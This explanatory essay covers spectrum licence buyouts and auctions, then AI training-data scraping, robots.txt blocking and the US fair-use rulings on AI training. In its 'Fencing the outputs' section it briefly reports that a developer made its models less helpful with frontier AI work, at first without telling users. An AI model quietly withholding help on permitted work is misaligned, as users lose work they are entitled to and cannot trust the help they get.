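Economists who favour buyouts point to the value lost when spectrum stays in its current use. If a channel is worth $20 million to a television station and $60 million to a telephone company, any payment in between leaves both better off, while a ten-year fight over whether the station deserves the money wastes the difference. Hazlett, Porter and Smith write that about 83% of local television channels carried no broadcast even after the digital switch, because regulators leave empty channels to prevent interference. They cite an estimate that consumers would gain more than $1 trillion if the remaining stations moved to cable or satellite. That figure is hard to check, but even a twentieth of it would have justified spending $10 billion.

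The objection is that the public gave the channels away and then bought them back. Taxes did not fund the $10 billion paid to stations, but that money would otherwise have gone to the Treasury. The objection is weaker where the owner had paid full price for the station, like the buyer in Tullock's trap. It is much stronger for investors who bought stations expecting the auction, and for original licensees, some of whom had received a channel free in the 1950s and earned money from it for sixty years before selling it.

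Buying out the C-band satellite companies is harder to defend than buying out television stations. The FCC had the power to change the satellite companies' licences, and the bidders were already covering the cost of the move. The companies could still threaten delay, through lawsuits or a slow transition, and the FCC paid them not to. This may well have been worth the money, but it encourages other licence holders to threaten delay too.

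Congress got the second digital channels back without paying the stations because it had said from the start that they were a loan. Formally, the original channels were a loan too, since every broadcaster had waived any claim to ownership under the 1927 Act. But by 2012, decades of routine renewal had led owners, buyers and banks to expect that stations would keep them.

### NextWave, EchoStar and "use it or lose it"

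Governments could avoid buyouts by attaching conditions to licences and taking back those whose holders do not meet them, but two American companies have shown that this is difficult.

In 1996 the FCC held a mobile telephone auction for small businesses. Winners paid 10% up front and the rest over ten years, with only interest due for the first six. A bidder could hold a licence for a tenth of its price, then keep it if the market rose or default if it fell. The largest winner, NextWave, bid about $4.7 billion for 63 licences covering more than 100 million people. Prices then dropped, and NextWave could not raise the money. The FCC asked Congress for a law to stop defaulting companies from using bankruptcy to keep their licences (Gregson, 1997, *FCC Asks Congress for New Auction Legislation and Procedures*). The FCC did not get one in time, and NextWave filed for bankruptcy in 1998.

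The FCC cancelled the licences and auctioned them again in early 2001, when telephone companies offered almost $16 billion. NextWave sued, and in 2003 the Supreme Court ruled for the company by eight votes to one. Bankruptcy law forbids a government agency to revoke a bankrupt company's licence just because the company has not paid a debt. The Court held that this applied to the FCC, which therefore could not repossess the licences even though it had in effect lent NextWave money against them. The $16 billion sale collapsed. NextWave settled with the government, returned some of the licences and sold the others, and eventually itself, to Cingular and Verizon for more than $5 billion. The spectrum had gone largely unused for years.

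EchoStar's licences came with construction deadlines. Its satellite television business, Dish, had been collecting spectrum since 2008. In 2011 and 2012 Dish bought one large block from two bankrupt satellite companies for about $2.8 billion. The FCC then allowed ordinary mobile service on that block, which made it far more valuable. The FCC also extended Dish's construction deadlines more than once. By 2023 Dish had built a network that reached over 70% of Americans, as promised, but it had few customers.

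In 2025 the FCC's chairman, Brendan Carr, opened a review of whether EchoStar was meeting its obligations, after SpaceX complained that EchoStar was barely using some of its frequencies. Within months EchoStar agreed to sell one group of licences to AT&T for about $23 billion and another to SpaceX for about $17 billion. The licences sold to SpaceX were the block from the bankrupt companies and others that Dish had bought at auction for about $1.6 billion. The FCC then dropped its review.

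The threat worked in moving spectrum to companies that wanted to use it, but EchoStar kept the proceeds, including the gain that the FCC had created by changing the rules. Not all of this was profit, because the company had spent billions on its network and owed a great deal of money. Still, a rule that lets the holder sell at full price just before losing the licence amounts to "use it or sell it". A company can also meet construction deadlines with a nearly empty network, because they depend on where a signal reaches and not on how many people use it. A stricter regulator could have cancelled the licences and resold them for the public's benefit, but after NextWave it would have had to expect years in court while customers waited.

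### Bands that nobody owns

Wi-Fi operates in bands that the FCC leaves unlicensed. Anyone may use an approved device there if it stays within the power limits, but must put up with interference from other lawful users. Nobody can collect a windfall by selling a place in these bands, so the benefit goes to users and the companies that serve them.

Low power makes sharing an open band possible, because a router in one flat hardly interferes with another three streets away. Open bands can fail when users do interfere with one another. *Unassigned Spectrum* (Bustamante, Gomez and colleagues, 2023) compares amateur radio with citizens' band radio, which the FCC opened for short personal messages. Amateurs must pass an examination, and volunteers monitor the airwaves and report people who break the rules. Citizens' band users only had to fill in a form, and that requirement was later dropped.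 When lorry drivers took up citizens' band radio in the 1970s to get around the new 55-mile-an-hour speed limit, the channels became badly congested.

Since 2015 the FCC has also run a shared band, at 3.55 to 3.7 gigahertz. Navy radar has first priority, companies that bought priority licences come next, and anyone else can use what is left. An automated system assigns channels and takes them back when the radar needs them. The International Center for Law & Economics' *The Invisible Infrastructure* points out that priority users may have to leave at short notice, which makes the band less suitable for services that need guaranteed capacity. A telephone company building a national network will pay far more for exclusive use.

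People who rely on an open band defend it as licence holders do. In 2020 the FCC opened 1,200 megahertz around 6 gigahertz to Wi-Fi, and mobile companies have asked for part of it ever since. Wi-Fi's supporters answer that people have already bought equipment that uses the band. The House voted in 2025 to keep the band out of future auctions, but the final law did not include that protection.

### Where auctions stand in 2026

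That law, which President Trump signed in July 2025, restored the FCC's power to hold auctions until September 2034 and required it to sell at least 800 megahertz. At least 100 megahertz must come from the remaining C-band by July 2027, and federal agencies must give up 500 megahertz for sale by 2032 (Slater and Emper 2026, *U.S. Needs More Commercial Spectrum to Lead on AI & Reindustrialization*). In June 2026 Carr announced a vote on a plan to auction 160 megahertz of the C-band in 2027, which would require moving the satellite companies again.

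Federal agencies are the largest remaining holders of spectrum. Slater and Emper say the agencies control about 60% of the most useful frequencies, though this is an industry estimate because nobody has audited the military's use. Agencies cannot sell their frequencies and keep the money, so buyouts like those for television stations would give them little reason to move. Congress also put two bands that the military uses off limits.

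Europe may instead stop reselling licences. A draft of the European Commission's Digital Networks Act, which Reuters saw before its planned presentation in January 2026, would in principle give mobile companies their licences for an unlimited time. According to ComSoc Techblog's *European Commission's Digital Networks Act to restructure European telecom regulations*, the Commission argues in the draft that this would encourage investment and trading, and adds "use-it-or-share-it or lose-it" conditions to discourage hoarding. EchoStar's sales suggest how such conditions might work.

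Removing the time limit from a new licence need not cost the public much, because bidders should offer more for it. If a licence yields $100 a year after costs and the interest rate is 5%, twenty years of it is worth about $1,250 and a permanent one $2,000. But an existing licence that has nearly expired is worth almost nothing, so an unlimited extension would give its holder about $2,000 in value. Governments could charge for the extension, but they would have to do so when they granted it, because anyone who bought the licence later would already have paid the seller its full price.

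## Scraping the web for training data

Companies could download the text of the web without first getting a licence, as they had to for a radio channel of their own. The non-profit Common Crawl had already done much of the downloading. It has saved copies of web pages since 2008 and lets anyone use them. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (Bouchaud and Ramaciotti, 2025) reports that cleaned-up versions of this archive supplied more than 80% of the training material for OpenAI's GPT-3 and Meta's Llama.

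### How a training set comes together

Raw web pages are full of menus, adverts and duplicates. Dataset builders strip these out, pick the languages they want and discard text they consider poor or offensive. To make the FineWeb-Edu dataset, the company Hugging Face had a language model grade half a million passages for educational value, from 0 to 5. It then trained a simpler program on those grades and used it to grade hundreds of millions more. It kept only passages that scored at least 3, roughly a tenth of the text.

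Developers also add material from many other places. The EU's AI Act requires them to publish a summary of their training data, using a form set out in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports more than 10 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of text. That is the highest range on the form, so the real figure could be 11 trillion or 100 trillion. The company also used more than a billion images and more than a million hours each of audio and video.

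OpenAI's sources include Common Crawl, its own crawler GPTBot, partner companies, and people's use of ChatGPT and Codex, subject to opt-outs. It also worked with professionals to create examples of office work and used its earlier models to generate synthetic data. OpenAI says its web collection began around March 2013, more than two years before the company was founded, so somebody else must have made the earliest copies.

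Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, is similar but also lists code and other datasets from GitHub and Hugging Face, commercially licensed text and images, and "acquired physical texts", which presumably means printed books that the company scanned. Neither company gives the share of its training data that came from each source.

### Whose material it was

Some of the scraped material belonged to nobody. Copyright has expired on old books, and US federal documents never had it. Anyone may copy them, and the first person to do so gets no right to stop others.

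Wikipedia articles and much of the code on GitHub have owners, who have given permission in advance for others to reuse their work on certain conditions. A user may have to credit the author, for example, or release any adaptation on the same terms. Chatbots rarely do either. Whether their developers must meet these conditions depends on whether they needed permission to train on the work.

Most of the web consists of news stories, blogs, photographs and other material that someone owns and has posted for other people to read. Forum and social media posts are more complicated because the writer usually holds the copyright but the platform controls access. *Training AI on User-Generated Content*, a note in the Texas Law Review, points out that platforms license users' posts to AI companies or train their own models on them. Licensing lets a platform earn money from posts that its users wrote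 for free.

Private material, such as a publisher's archive or a person's chats, is harder to get without someone's cooperation. *AI and Doctrinal Collapse* (Solow-Niederman, 2026) describes how companies "buy" data from other businesses or "ask" for it through privacy policies and terms of service that users accept in bulk.

Finally, some developers used pirated books. The copyright owners had neither posted these books nor agreed to anything, and the people who uploaded them had no right to share them. Authors sued Anthropic over such copies, and the company settled for $1.5 billion.

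### What the copiers gained

Data are non-rival, meaning many people can use them at once without using them up. The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti argued in a 2020 paper that society gains when many firms use the same data, but that a firm that controls data may hoard them to keep competitors out. The usual argument for giving a resource an owner is that people will otherwise exhaust it. That argument does not apply to text that already exists, but it may still apply to text that nobody has written yet, if authors stop expecting to be paid.

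In *Data Property* (2023), Grimmelmann and Mulligan propose that a person possesses data by controlling at least one copy. Their leading example is a sports videographer who kept backups on MegaUpload, a file-sharing site that the US government shut down in 2012. His hard drive crashed at about the same time, and he could not get his videos back. Copyright did not help him because nobody had copied the videos. Grimmelmann and Mulligan would give him a property right against anyone who destroys his data or cuts off his access to it, but no right over copies that other people hold.

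Under that proposal, an author whose page a crawler has copied still controls the original and has lost nothing that the property right protects. The developer would own its copy and could sue a hacker who wiped it. Authors who want payment would still have to rely on copyright.

*Possessing Intangibles* (Marinotti 2022) takes an approach closer to Rose's. It argues that possession never required physical control, because its purpose is to show others who has a claim, which is possible for digital things too. By this standard, AI companies were poor possessors. A homesteader filed at a public land office, and a trespasser seeking title by adverse possession must occupy the land openly. But developers mostly kept their training sets secret, so authors had no clear moment at which to object.

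Readers and buyers are scarce, though the data is not. A person who gets an answer from a chatbot may not visit the page it came from, and a model trained on illustrations can produce pictures that compete with the illustrators'. Judges consider that kind of harm under the fourth factor of fair use.

Early developers also gained an advantage that a newcomer today would not get from copying alone. Their products attracted users, whose conversations became training data. Their older models now write training material for newer ones, as GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 did for GPT-6 Astra. A newcomer without users or earlier models has to buy such data or train without it.

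### Websites start to refuse

A site owner can post a file called robots.txt, which names crawlers and the pages they should avoid. Compliance is voluntary, and the file's legal force is disputed. In August 2023 OpenAI announced that sites could use the file to block its crawler, GPTBot, but the company had already trained GPT-4. Google offered a similar control for its models in September.

Many site owners acted quickly. *Free to Leave, Choosing to Stay* (2026) examines archived copies of the files for 93 heavily cited sites that block GPTBot today. Between 38% and 47% of them added the block within 30 days, and about 60% within 120 days.

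The first large audit of the effect was *Consent in Crisis* (2024), in which the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group, checked 14,000 web domains. The group examined C4, Google's cleaned copy of Common Crawl pages from 2019. Within a year, robots.txt restrictions had gone from covering almost none of C4 to more than 5% of its text, and more than 28% of the text from its most actively maintained sources. Sites whose terms of service restricted crawling accounted for 45% of C4.

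The newest count, AnswerIndex's *llms.txt Adoption & AI Crawler Blocking Index* (2026), checked the 10,000 most popular sites on November 25, 2026, and could read the robots.txt files of 6,368. Of these, 16.8% blocked GPTBot and 17.8% blocked Common Crawl's crawler, the most often blocked of the 14 tested. Only 6.7% blocked the crawler for OpenAI's search, which can send readers to the site.

AnswerIndex first reported 25.2% for GPTBot, counting 715 sites that refused its requests for robots.txt as blocking every crawler. The technical standard tells crawlers to treat such sites as having no rules, so the corrected figure of 16.8% is the right measure of the rules in robots.txt files. But sites that refuse these requests probably turn away other automated visitors too, and 16.8% may therefore understate how much of the web is closed in practice.

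Other counts differ because they use different lists and definitions. *State of Web Access 2026* (2026), by Zyte, which sells web-scraping services, found that 12.7% of sites name AI crawlers in a blocking rule and that another 27.2% block all bots. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that only 4% of the top million sites block Google's search crawler. The 27.2% figure is hard to reconcile with this unless Zyte counts rules that close only part of a site or many sites make an exception for Google.

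News publishers have blocked AI crawlers far more often than other site owners. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found in 2025 that 34.2% of news outlets blocked GPTBot. The share was 55.4% among outlets that a media-rating site judged highly factual and 3.7% among those it rated low. In 2026, Zyte's *Four in 10 sites block AI bots with robots.txt* reported that 64% of newspaper sites named at least one AI crawler in a blocking rule. Reuters and Time now block every AI bot they have not approved, according to *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* (Southern, 2026).

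The evidence is mixed on whether this blocking has made training data worse. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that more than 20% of the text FineWeb-Edu collected before 2024 came from pages now closed to Common Crawl. In the broader FineWeb dataset, the share of text from highly factual news outlets fell from 0.46% in 2020 to 0.26% in 2025. But the share of FineWeb that scored well for educational value rose slightly, from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since. Plenty of good text evidently remains open to crawlers, though the educational score doesn't measure whether text is true.

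Blocking can hurt the site as well. PPC Land reports on a study by Rutgers Business School and the Wharton School in which news publishers that blocked AI crawlers lost about 7% of their weekly traffic within six weeks. A publisher that earns $100,000 a week from its visitors would then need about $7,000 a week in licence fees to make up the loss. A single publisher may struggle to get those fees, because a developer can often find the same facts on a site that has not blocked it. Publishers might do better if they all blocked at once, but each has a reason to keep allowing crawlers while the others block them.

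### Who arrives too late

A new rule in robots.txt applies to future visits and does not remove copies that a developer already holds. This favours companies that crawled early. Newcomers can partly catch up because most of Common Crawl's old archives can still be downloaded, but they have more trouble getting pages that other companies' crawlers collected before the sites closed to crawlers, and anything those sites have published since.

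The handicap is also larger for newcomers that follow opt-outs more strictly. The Swiss AI Initiative (2026), a public project, trained its Apertus model on 17 trillion tokens and filtered the data to comply with robots.txt. A developer that filters an old archive by today's rules gives up pages that earlier companies copied freely. OpenAI says it also applies opt-outs to public datasets where the signals are available, but it cannot easily remove what its models learned before 2023.

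Money helps a company get training data more than an early start. Willison reports in *Inkling* that the AI company Thinking Machines, founded in 2025, trained its Inkling model on 45 trillion tokens of text, images, audio and video. Websites that had closed to scrapers did not stop it. Solow-Niederman still expects the system to favour large firms, because they can afford to buy data and have the most users to ask for it. University laboratories often have neither the money nor the users.

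Researchers and archives are also losing access. *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a replacement protocol, explains that robots.txt cannot permit a crawler for one purpose and forbid it for another. More than a third of the crawler requests the paper covers come from bots that serve several purposes. An owner who blocks Common Crawl to keep out AI companies therefore also shuts out the linguists and historians who use it. The Guardian and the New York Times have begun to restrict the Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, because of worries about AI, according to The Current. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (2025) warns that the damage could extend to heritage institutions and other non-commercial collectors.

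### Learning or taking

OpenAI says publicly that "training AI models using publicly available internet materials is fair use". In court papers that Solow-Niederman quotes, the company says that nobody can "monopolize facts or the rules of language", and that its models extract ideas and facts that copyright has never covered. The legal scholars Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey made a similar argument in *Fair Learning* (2021). Copyright protects an author's expression, and they think a machine should generally be free to copy a work to learn from the parts that aren't protected. They also point out that the works in a typical training set have far too many owners for a developer to get a license from each one.

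The large number of owners is a strong objection to a property rule, but a much weaker one to a liability rule, which would let developers use the data without permission and pay a set price. The comparison with human learning is also limited, because a novelist who learns from a thousand books does not keep copies of them all on a server and cannot write for millions of customers at once.

Critics see the same copying as a seizure. Startup Daily's *Data nullius* (2025), an essay republished from The Conversation, compares AI companies with the British colonists who treated Australia as *terra nullius*, land belonging to no one. Australia's High Court rejected that doctrine in the *Mabo* case of 1992. The legal scholar Julie Cohen had already used the phrase "biopolitical public domain" for how companies treat personal data as raw material that they can freely take and turn into private property.

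In both cases, much of the justification rested on a convenient label. Grotius's followers could call a hunting ground unoccupied because nobody had ploughed it, and developers call a page "publicly available" because nobody has put it behind a password. Neither label depends on what the people concerned thought they were giving up. Someone who posted holiday photographs in 2009 was agreeing to let friends and strangers look at them, and could hardly have had image generators in mind.

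But the comparison misdescribes the developers' legal argument. Fair use is a defence for copying someone else's work, so a company that pleads it is not claiming that the work has no owner. The author also keeps the work, unlike the Kiowa, who lost their land.

The comparison fits much better where the law recognises no owner. American privacy law gives people little protection for personal details they have made public. Copyright usually does not cover stories and designs that a community has handed down for generations, because they have no single author or are too old. A scraper may need no defence for using such material. The essay proposes data sovereignty, under which First Nations communities would own their data and could refuse a use at any time.

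### Public to copy, private to disclose

Solow-Niederman mainly objects that developers change how they describe the data to suit the occasion. OpenAI calls web pages public when it explains why it could copy them. But when authors suing the company in *Tremblay v. OpenAI* asked to see a dataset used for GPT-4, it resisted and called the dataset proprietary. Anthropic argued in another case that disclosing a specific training dataset would do it serious competitive harm.

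She thinks the companies' opportunism is only part of the explanation. Copyright law and privacy law govern the same data but have different aims and define "public" differently. A company that persuades people a page is public weakens both the author's copyright objection and the privacy objection of anyone mentioned on the page. She calls this "doctrinal collapse".

The companies can partly answer that the way a developer combines public material may still be secret. A rival could learn a good deal from knowing which pages a developer chose and how it filtered and weighted them. This justifies keeping those details from rivals, but not refusing to tell an author whether her book was included, since the answer would reveal very little about the rest of the data.

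Lawmakers have begun to require disclosure, with modest results. A California law that took effect in January 2026 makes developers describe their training data. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had posted documents by the deadline, according to Mondaq, but Elon Musk's xAI sued to block the law, arguing that it would expose trade secrets. Commentators cited in *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* think compliance by xAI's rivals weakens that claim, though it may only show how little a company can disclose and still claim to comply. Willison found almost nothing of interest in Thinking Machines' document.

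The European form has produced more, but an author still cannot use OpenAI's or Anthropic's summary to find out whether her own site is in the data. OpenAI lists academic repositories and "community and general-interest sites" among its most relevant sources but does not name any. *GPAI Training Transparency*, a project of the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin, found 80 of these summaries and none for another 46 models that the lab thinks need one. It gave GPT-6 Astra's summary a C+ for transparency and Claude Opus 5's a C, and gave both a D+ for usefulness. Apertus and other models from small or public developers got the best grades.

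### Fencing the outputs

Developers have meanwhile made claims over what their models produce. Anthropic's terms of service forbid customers to use Claude to develop competing models. In 2026 the company also made its newest models less helpful with work on frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. Willison pointed out in *If Claude Fable stops helping you, you'll never know* that Anthropic first planned to do this without telling users. Anthropic later revised its documentation to say that these safeguards no longer differed in kind from the model's other safeguards.

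OpenAI's terms have barred customers from using its output to build competing models since at least 2023. In January 2025 the company said that the Chinese developer DeepSeek "may have inappropriately distilled our models", meaning that DeepSeek may have trained its own model on the output of OpenAI's models. Solow-Niederman notes that OpenAI had not sued or said which right DeepSeek had infringed.

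The companies copied other people's work without asking, and now forbid others to train on their models' answers. This looks like a first taker fencing a claim. The ban also protects the lead they gained by copying early, since a rival that could train on a strong model's answers would not need to repeat all the work behind it.

The companies can reply that they produce their outputs rather than find them, since each answer takes computing power and the model behind it may have cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The incentive argument that won the whalers their case in *Ghen v. Rich* might protect a model's developer. But it would protect a newspaper just as well, since reporting costs money too, and the developers do not accept the argument when newspapers make it.

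Developers can also say that their customers agreed to the terms, while nobody agrees to anything by reading an open web page. That difference is real, but it is awkward to rely on when 45% of C4 came from sites whose terms restricted crawling. A developer that ignored those terms needs a reason why its own should count for more, and its best one is that its customers had to open an account and click to accept.

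AI developers' protection for their chatbots' output is also weaker than a homesteader's protection for land. American copyright does not cover text that a machine wrote without a human author, so the companies rely mainly on contracts, which bind only the people who accepted them. If a customer posts a thousand chatbot answers on a public blog and another company's crawler copies them, that company has accepted no contract, and by OpenAI's own account of fair use it is learning from publicly available material. To stop it, the developers would need something like the government recognition that claim clubs eventually needed to defend their boundaries against strangers.

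## US rulings on training and the Anthropic settlement

In 2025 American judges began to decide whether AI developers had needed permission to copy works for training. They decide each case by weighing all four fair-use factors together.

Most of the argument in the AI cases has been about the first factor, the purpose of the copying, and the fourth, its effect on the market. The first factor helps the defendant if the use is "transformative", meaning that it serves a new purpose, as when a parodist borrows from a song to mock it. Under the fourth, a judge considers the market harm if everyone copied in the same way. The second factor, the nature of the work, usually favours novelists because their books are creative. The third, the amount copied, can favour even a defendant who copied an entire book, if the purpose required all of it.

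### Anthropic's books

Anthropic downloaded more than seven million copies of books from pirate sites, and later bought print books, removed the bindings and scanned the pages. IP Update reports that the company wanted a central library of "all the books in the world". Anthropic trained language models on selections from this library. Three writers, Andrea Bartz, Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson, sued the company in 2024.

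On June 23, 2025, before any trial, Judge William Alsup of the federal district court in San Francisco ruled separately on training, scanning and piracy.

Judge Alsup held that training was fair use. *Anthropic AI decision on copyright fair use* (Sookman, 2025) quotes his summary, which calls the use "exceedingly transformative". Alsup compared the models to an aspiring writer who reads books in order to produce something different. The authors suing Anthropic had not alleged that Claude gave users copies of their books, and Alsup said the case would have been different if they had.

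Under the fourth factor, the authors argued that Claude would produce a flood of books competing with theirs. Alsup compared this to complaining about schools teaching children to write well, and said that copyright does not protect authors from new competitors. He also did not count as market harm the fees that Anthropic might have paid for permission to train. *District Court Finds That Using Copyrighted Works to Train Large Language Models* (Chauvet and Mottahed, 2025) reports that he found training did not displace demand for the originals. The Copyright Alliance, which represents rights holders, complained in *Fair Use Decision Fumbles Training Analysis but Sends Clear Piracy Message* that he had "glossed over" the most important factor.

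Scanning the purchased books was also fair use. Anthropic had paid for each copy, destroyed the paper version and kept one digital replacement, which it did not pass on to anyone.

Judge Alsup ruled that the pirated library was not fair use, because each download took the place of a purchase. He doubted that any later use could excuse pirating a book that was on sale, but he did not need to decide that question. Anthropic had kept the pirated files as a general library even after deciding never to train on them again, according to a passage reprinted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Judge Alsup grants partial summary judgment to Anthropic* (2025).

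Anthropic therefore kept its models, its scanned library and a ruling that training was lawful, but still faced a trial over the downloads. The risk at trial was statutory damages, which a copyright owner can claim without proving any loss. They start at $750 per work for ordinary infringement and reach $150,000 if the infringement was wilful. In July, Alsup let the owners of the pirated books sue as a class. For the 482,460 works the parties eventually listed, the minimum was about $362 million and the maximum about $72 billion.

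### Meta and the theory of dilution

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided a similar lawsuit against Meta. Thirteen authors, including Sarah Silverman and Junot Díaz, had sued over 666 books, according to PPC Land's *Court rules Meta used copyrighted books legally for AI training*. Meta had discussed licences with publishers but dropped the idea. It trained its Llama models on copies of the books from "shadow libraries", online collections of pirated works. Goodwin's *Northern District of California Judge Rules That Meta's Training of AI Models* (2025) adds that Meta trained the models further to stop them from memorising and repeating text.

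Chhabria (2025), in *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, found that the first fair use factor favoured Meta and the second favoured the authors. He considered Meta's use highly transformative because people read books to learn or to enjoy themselves, while Llama's users want help with emails, code or translation. He was more lenient than Alsup about piracy. He thought the downloads had to be judged together with the training they were for, so the pirated source did not by itself defeat the defence.

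The authors made two main arguments under the fourth factor. They said Llama could reproduce parts of their books, but the evidence showed that it would not produce more than about 50 words from any of them, even when testers tried to make it. They also said they had lost the fees Meta should have paid for training. Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit* quotes Chhabria calling both arguments "clear losers".

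Judge Chhabria thought the authors could have won with a third argument, which they had barely made. A model trained on books can write an almost unlimited number of new ones, and readers may buy those instead. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the case, *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc*, calls this "indirect substitution", but it is better known as market dilution. Chhabria gave biography as an example. Robert Caro's biography of Lyndon Johnson would probably keep its readers, but a less famous biographer might lose most of hers to cheap machine-written biographies of the same person.

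Suppose a romance novelist sells 5,000 books a year and earns $2 on each. If machine-written romances take a fifth of her sales, she loses $2,000 a year, even though none of them contains a sentence of hers.

Chhabria ruled for Meta, writing that the authors "presented no meaningful evidence on market dilution at all" (quoted in Sookman (2025), *Meta copyright AI success in recent legal battles*). He also remarked that in most cases training without permission would probably be illegal because of dilution, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Meta prevails on fair use in AI training in Kadrey v. Meta* (2025). That remark is not binding on anyone, including Chhabria.

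Chhabria rejected Alsup's comparison with student writers (Ballard Spahr, 2025). He seems right, because the fourth fair use factor is about practical effects, and the number of competing works makes a practical difference to authors.

But his theory has problems. Copyright normally protects authors against copying, and human novelists dilute one another's markets all the time without owing anything. An author would also have to show that the copying caused the harm, and a model trained only on old books and licensed ones might have written romances nearly as well. Removing any one novel from the training data would make no noticeable difference. Authors can reply that the fourth factor covers the effect of everyone copying in the same way, so the proper comparison is with a model trained on no unlicensed novels. Building such a model to test the claim would be useful, but expensive for thirteen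 authors.

Meta kept its models and owed the thirteen authors nothing for training. They had not sued as a class, so other authors could still sue with better evidence. The thirteen also still had a claim over the downloading. Meta had used peer-to-peer software, in which a computer that downloads a file may also upload pieces of it to others.

### Westlaw's headnotes

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross* is older than either of the California cases and involved a much simpler kind of AI. Anyone may copy judges' opinions for free. Editors at Westlaw, Thomson Reuters' legal research service, add "headnotes", which are short summaries of the points of law in each opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted a search engine that would answer lawyers' plain-language questions with passages from opinions.

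Ross needed examples of questions and good answers to train its engine. Thomson Reuters had refused to license its content, so Ross paid a company called LegalEase to write about 25,000 memos. Each memo had a legal question and four to six passages from judicial opinions, graded as great, good, topical or irrelevant. The writers based the questions on thousands of headnotes, and the "great" answer was most often the passage that Westlaw linked to the headnote. The engine learned from the memos which passages answer which questions. It showed users only passages from opinions, never headnotes.

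Thomson Reuters sued Ross in 2020. Ross closed the following year and blamed the cost of the lawsuit, according to Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit* (2026).

Judge Stephanos Bibas, an appeals judge sitting as a trial judge in Delaware, decided in 2023 that a jury should hear the fair-use question, but he changed his mind in February 2025. In a batch of 2,830 headnotes, he found 2,243 for which the memo question was so close to the headnote, and so unlike the court opinion, that no reasonable juror could doubt the copying. He held under the first factor that Ross's use was not transformative because Ross had copied the headnotes to build a rival research tool more easily. He found that the second and third factors favored Ross because the headnotes were not very creative and Ross's users never saw them.

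Bibas gave the fourth factor to Thomson Reuters because Ross harmed both the existing market for Westlaw and a potential market for Westlaw's content as training data, according to Stevens & Lee's *Third Circuit Poised to Decide Whether Training an AI Model on Copyrighted*. It did not matter to him whether Thomson Reuters had ever sold such data. He wrote in *Thomson Reuters v. ROSS Intelligence* that "the effect on a potential market for AI training data is enough" (quoted in Sag 2025). Skadden's *Court Reverses Itself in AI Training Data Case* (2025) explains that he put the burden on Ross, which had not shown that no such market could exist.

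The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court in Philadelphia, upheld his ruling on September 29, 2026. Writing for three judges in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Montgomery-Reeves (2026) called it "no more than an ordinary copyright case". In its opening summary of its reasons, the court relied on Ross having "aspired to be a direct competitor" and having used the headnotes for a highly similar purpose. Ross had advertised itself against Westlaw at similar prices, and some law firms had switched.

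That summary does not mention a market for training data, which was the most far-reaching part of Bibas's reasoning. An appeals court can uphold a result without adopting every reason the trial judge gave for it. The facts also limit the ruling's reach. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that the court stressed that this was not a generative AI case, though copyright lawyers expect litigants to test its reasoning in such cases almost immediately. A developer that trains a chatbot on spy novels can say that it does not publish spy novels, but that answer is weaker if many users ask the chatbot for them.

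Brinsa (2026), in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model*, thinks the court cared about what the model was for and cared little that there was a model. This seems a fair reading, and it could help or hurt chatbot developers, since people use chatbots for thousands of purposes. Madigan (2026), writing for the Copyright Alliance in *Fair Use Analysis in 'Thomson Reuters' Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried*, sees the ruling as a warning to developers. Authors Alliance, which supports wider access to authors' work, disagrees with the ruling. Its *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (2026) criticises the court's treatment of "merger", the doctrine that nobody can own the wording of an idea if there are only a few ways to express it.

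Ross had been out of business for five years by the time an appeals court heard its argument, while Anthropic and Meta kept selling and improving their models throughout their cases.

### Is a lost licence fee a loss?

Chhabria and Alsup refused to count lost licensing fees for training as harm, but Bibas did count them. This dispute is old in copyright law, and the sums involved in AI have made it much more important.

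Suppose a publisher would charge $1,000 for permission to train on a book, and a developer copies the book without paying. The publisher has lost $1,000 only if the use is unfair, because fair use requires no payment. A judge who counts the $1,000 as harm in order to decide whether the use is fair has therefore assumed that it is unfair. A copyright owner could charge for almost any use, including quotations in a hostile review, so if every possible fee counted as harm, the fourth factor would always favour the owner.

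Copyright owners reply that leaving the fee out is also circular, because a judge who ignores it has assumed that the use is fair. They note that Congress told courts to consider the effect on the "potential market" for a work. If publishers are already selling training licences, a developer that takes the same material for free has cost them a sale.

Logic alone cannot settle this, so courts have looked for a practical limit. In *American Geophysical Union v. Texaco* (1994), the federal appeals court in New York ruled on an oil company's photocopying of journal articles for its scientists' files. The majority admitted the circularity and counted lost fees only in markets that were "traditional, reasonable, or likely to be developed". Photocopying licences met that test because a clearing house was already selling them. A dissenting judge thought the reasoning was still circular.

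Later courts added that an owner cannot claim fees for a transformative use merely by offering to sell a licence for it. This largely explains why the AI rulings disagree. Alsup and Chhabria found training highly transformative and so did not count lost licence fees as market harm, while Bibas counted them because he found that Ross's use was not transformative. A judge's view of the first factor therefore decides much of the fourth. Ross relied on this connection on appeal, arguing that its AI was so "transformational" that the court should consider market harm more narrowly. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* reports that the judges wondered whether the burden of proving or disproving harm should drive the analysis at all.

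Ross also argued that there was no training market to harm, since nobody else had used headnotes for AI. Thomson Reuters answered that Ross had paid a third party after being refused a licence, which showed that the data had a price. The payment does show demand, but Thomson Reuters did not want to sell to a rival, so it lost its ability to keep the rival out more than it lost a fee. The harm to Westlaw's own sales is a much firmer basis for the ruling, because a judge can recognise lost subscriptions without first deciding whether anyone owed a fee.

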